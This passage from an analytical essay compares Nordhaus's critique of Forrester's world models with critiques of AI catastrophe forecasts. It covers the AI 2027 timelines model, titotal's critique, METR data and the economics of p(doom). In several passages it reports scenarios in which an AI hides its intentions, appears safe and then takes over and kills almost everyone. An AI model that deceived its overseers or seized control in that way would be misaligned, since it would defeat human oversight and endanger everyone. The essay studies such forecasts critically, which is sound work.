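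I think Keen's charge is largely right about the damage function but too strong for the model as a whole. His more serious objection is that DICE can't produce an economic collapse however high the damages. Standard versions of the model set the growth of technology in advance, and warming doesn't slow it. An economy that grows by 1.5 per cent a year reaches about 4.4 times its original size in a century, and losing 8 per cent of that still leaves it about four times its original size. Forrester made the opposite kind of assumption by giving his model a stock of resources that can't recover.

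### Testing for an AI-driven growth explosion

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, examined the opposite possibility, that computing and AI will make growth accelerate without limit. The result again depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between information capital (such as computers and software) and labour. Labour is now the scarce input, and if the elasticity is below 1, it eventually holds back output however good the machines become. If the elasticity is above 1, the share of income going to machines grows, and growth accelerates because output can be invested in more machines.

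*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation: labour is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. A simplified version, which is not Nordhaus's own calculation, shows the mechanism. If the capital stock grows as fast as output and *s* is capital's share of income, then:

growth of output = 10% × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

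With an elasticity of 1.25, *s* itself rises by 2 per cent of its value each year. Starting from a share of 20 per cent:

| Years from start | Capital's share of income | Annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.5% |
| 35 | 40% | 6.7% |
| 55 | 60% | 15% |
| 69 | 80% | 40% |
| 80 | approaching 100% | no limit |

The pace of invention stays constant, but growth explodes after 80 years. The explosion comes after about 50 years with an elasticity of 1.5, after about 175 years with an elasticity of 1.1, and never with an elasticity of 1.

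Nordhaus derived six signs that such an economy should show and looked for them, mainly in US statistics:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income heads towards 100% | Rising, but slowly |
| Capital goods become cheap ever faster | Outside computing, prices fell slowly |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was falling slightly |
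| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Rising, but slowly |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Four of the six were moving away from a singularity. The other two were moving towards one, but too slowly for it to arrive before 2100, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Two of the tests are easy to update. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses has recently grown by about 2 per cent a year. That is well above the 0.7 per cent Nordhaus recorded for 1973 to 1989 but below the 2.4 per cent of 1948 to 1973, so it doesn't look like an explosion. Labour's share gives more support to the hypothesis. Employees' pay and benefits now make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, down from a peak around 1970. The rest includes taxes and the earnings of the self-employed as well as income from capital. Even if labour's share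 fell by half a percentage point every year, it would take about a century to reach zero.

These are tests for explosive growth, not for catastrophe. An AI system could help to cause a disaster while productivity grew at 2 per cent, and a growth explosion could in principle go well. The tests also assume that the elasticity stays the same, and the decades of warning in the table above depend on that assumption. If AI systems became able to do most remaining kinds of work within a few years, the elasticity would jump, and earlier statistics would have given little sign of it.

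## The charges applied to models of AI catastrophe

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the most direct comparison between the 1970s world models and forecasts of AI disaster. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) puts AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025, in the same tradition as *The Limits to Growth*. In both cases, he argues, people who feared the end of the world used simulations and charts to make their fear look objective. He doesn't mention Nordhaus, and an earlier post of his on Forrester mentions neither Nordhaus nor AI 2027.

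No published critique of an AI model appears to cite the 1973 review, so the link is mostly implicit. eoinaldo retells the dispute at length and applies its lesson to Covid and degrowth. Krugman promised a longer essay on Nordhaus, but *The Great Bill Nordhaus, RIP* (Litan, 2026) still described it as a plan on 8 November. A project on whether anyone can know what to do about AI also produced notes on *The Limits to Growth*.

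Other critics independently raised similar objections. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who feared AI had no mathematical model of how it would destroy humanity, and asked for one that others could test against data. Harford (2026) objects in *The problem with P(doom)* that people who can't keep all the considerations in their heads make up a number and call it p(doom), short for the probability of doom.

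Forrester's model had the kind of equations that Cowen asked for, but Nordhaus objected to the data. AI 2027 was published with a simulation and some data, so it is a good test of his charge.

### What AI 2027 calculated

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote AI 2027 as a story with forecasts attached. In the story, AI systems take over programming early in 2027 and then speed up AI research. Within about a year they reach superintelligence, becoming much better than the best people at every mental task. In the ending the group thought more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

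Unlike the collapse in World2, the deaths in AI 2027 were not calculated from equations. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says the timing forecasts came late and mainly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little. They chose the AI's goals from several hypotheses they had written out. Lifland remembers giving the chosen hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

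The timelines model forecasts only the date when a company first has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that gives AI systems tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. If an AI succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks that take people an hour, its 80 per cent time horizon is one hour.

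The forecasters began with a time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and let it double every 4.5 months. They gave about 45 per cent weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. They then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain numbers.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

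The superexponential curve has an odd property. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is:

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 ÷ 0.10 = 60 months

Capability therefore becomes infinite after five years. If each doubling takes only 5 per cent less time, the sum is 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120 months, or ten years.

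| Doublings | Capability compared with the start | Months if doublings stay equal | Months if each is 5% shorter | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 60 | 48 | 39 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 120 | 77 | 53 |
| No limit | infinite | never | 120 | 60 |

After three doublings the curves are less than two months apart, a gap that ordinary measurement noise could easily hide. World2's fit to history left its extraction curve similarly uncertain.

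A superexponential curve also makes other assumptions matter less. One AI 2027 forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland thought it would need ten years. Ignoring any help from AI, it takes about 45 months to reach the shorter horizon and 73 to reach the longer one if every doubling takes 4.5 months. If each doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the last, it takes 29 and 37 months. The 80-fold disagreement about the required horizon therefore moves the date by only eight months on the superexponential curve, compared with about 28 when the doublings are equal.

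### titotal's critique and the authors' answer

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal rebuilt AI 2027's curves from the code. Nordhaus had done much the same when he built "a model of the Forrester model", as he put it in a recollection quoted in Conversable Economist's *Nordhaus Reflects on Technology and Climate Change* (2024).

titotal's main target was the 10 per cent. The forecasters had treated it as certain and offered little evidence for it, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model. The date of infinite capability doesn't depend on the starting horizon at all. When a reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

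titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's eleven data points. Both fit about equally well, so the data could not determine the curve's shape. One curve gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

The team's preferred method, which added several steps, also relied on judgement. The forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, but the simulation used dates they had entered by hand. Lifland replied that the fitted curve had informed those dates.

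titotal also ran the model backwards, much as the Sussex group had started World2 in 1850. It implied that AI progress was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of help from AI, whereas one of the forecasters had put that help at 3 to 30 per cent.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI 2027 team blamed the poor fit to the past largely on a bug. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The corrections, along with a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 per cent. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched the past much better, but the team admitted that this was luck, since they hadn't run that test before publishing.

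They defended the superexponential shape and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Ordinary doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must accelerate at some point if such an AI is possible. They also argued that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, which should make the later doublings easier. These arguments give some reason to expect acceleration, but they don't show that it has begun, or that the right number is 10 per cent rather than 5.

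In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought much of the dispute was about how closely a model must match past data, and that titotal sometimes asked for too much. But a closer match would not have helped much, because very different curves already fitted the same eleven points. Taken literally, Nordhaus's charge is too strong for this model, whose starting point and initial pace came from measurements, but it does apply to the number that made the curve bend upwards.

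Publishing the code made the assumptions easy to challenge, as Forrester had said a written model would. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes a rerun of the model with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero.

### What newer data did to the forecasts

Nordhaus objected to forecasting 130 years ahead, but AI 2027 made predictions that anyone could check within months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. With data up to July 2026, the figure rose to about 75 per cent.

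The team also built a new model and kept revising it. The milestones in this table differ, so the dates are not directly comparable:

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 model, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 (Lifland's median) |
| Same model after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 (Lifland's median) |
| Update of April 2026 | Company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
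| Update of November 2026 | Company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones | Likely in 2027 |

Some of these revisions came from measurements and others from judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months after METR released new data. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added evidence from how much AI speeds up programmers and from AI companies' revenue.

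The largest revision followed an eleven-week METR investigation at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes an internal index, combining scores from many tests, that had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions.

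METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The arithmetic is roughly:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

If AI accounted for only 40 per cent of the acceleration, the result would be about 1.4. The forecasters therefore combined a measured change with a guess about its cause. The public version of METR's report leaves out the evidence for ruling out one other possible cause, faster growth in computing power.

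Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4 per cent. They estimated that AI was now speeding up research about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. The failure is a reason to distrust the model's dates, though in this case the model had forecast progress that was too slow.

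Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) had underestimated it the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

All these data measure how fast AI improves, not how likely it is to kill people. Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, has put the probability of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. METR's measurements can't confirm or refute that estimate, and Harford's objection to made-up numbers applies most strongly to it.

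### Bottlenecks, money and politics

Nordhaus complained that the people in World2 never react, but the people in AI 2027 do. China steals the leading American model, a whistleblower leaks warnings about the model's behaviour, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow AI development. In one ending, development slows for a few months and humanity survives.

The forecasts of timing include fewer reactions. In the original model, hardware improved at its usual pace whatever happened to research. Lifland and Kokotajlo now expect growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would delay progress. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although its authors call for a slowdown. Such a forecast can serve as a warning, but estimating the probability of disaster also requires estimating how likely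 governments and companies are to act.

Computing power may be the most important bottleneck. AI systems can do the work of more researchers, but researchers also need computers for their experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. As an illustration, which comes from neither AI 2027 nor its critics, suppose that research labour and computing power start out equally important. AI then multiplies research labour by 100 while computing power stays the same:

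| Elasticity of substitution | Research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

The lowest figure would be a modest improvement, while the highest might produce something like the takeoff in AI 2027. Economists disagree just as widely about the whole economy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1 to 30 per cent. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows an expanded set of the indicators Nordhaus proposed for detecting explosive growth.

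Recht describes a feedback that works in the opposite direction from a rising ore price. He calls scenarios such as AI 2027 "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on the stated goals of companies with trillions of dollars to spend. But a well-funded plan can be a good basis for a forecast. If Recht is right, the prediction depends heavily on whether investors keep funding the plan and governments keep allowing it. Extrapolating a curve fitted to past progress assumes that both will continue.

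### An economic model of p(doom)

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner include a response to danger by asking how much a rational person would give up to make human extinction less likely. Their scenarios range from extinction, after a misaligned AI takes over, to unprecedented abundance. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on AI safety, and that in some cases the person would prefer that nobody develop such AI.

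A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows why small probabilities have such large effects. When US agencies set safety rules, they value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, lowering everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 per person, and lowering it by a tenth of a point is worth $10,000.

This answers the charge about missing responses better than the charge about data. The probability of extinction and the amount by which safety spending reduces it are both inputs, and nobody has measured either. The model also describes what one sensible decision-maker would choose. Companies and countries racing each other may spend far less on safety, because each bears only part of the risk it creates.

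### How AI risk differs from a shortage of ore

Markets don't price the risk of extinction as they do copper, because nobody could collect on a bet that extinction would happen. The feedback missing from models of AI catastrophe is therefore mostly political, as Nordhaus thought it might be for clean air and water. Economists have no standard curve for how quickly governments respond to a danger they have never seen.

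Substitution relieves scarcity in Nordhaus's argument, but in AI research it could also speed up the process that people are worried about. The scarce resource there is skilled human labour, and expensive researchers give companies a reason to automate their work. Substitution speeds up the process if the machines then help to build better machines. Adding realistic incentives to AI 2027 might therefore make its forecast date earlier or later.

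People may also have little time to adapt. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. In the deadlier ending of AI 2027, the AI appears safe and cures most diseases before it attacks, so people get no warning like a rising ore price in the final years. But this argument depends on the forecast it is meant to support. Anyone who doubts that AI will improve so suddenly, or hide its intentions so well, will also expect people to have more time to respond.

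Even if every charge against an AI model were correct, the danger could still be real. Alexander made this point in 2023 in reply to another Cowen essay, which stressed how little anyone can foresee about AI. He called it a fallacy to go from "we can't know what will happen" to "it will be fine". titotal didn't draw that conclusion, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI 2027 team agreed, but said such plans must also allow for AI arriving soon. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which takes years to pay off. A student who ignores AI because the forecasts are poor is still assuming that it won't transform the profession soon.
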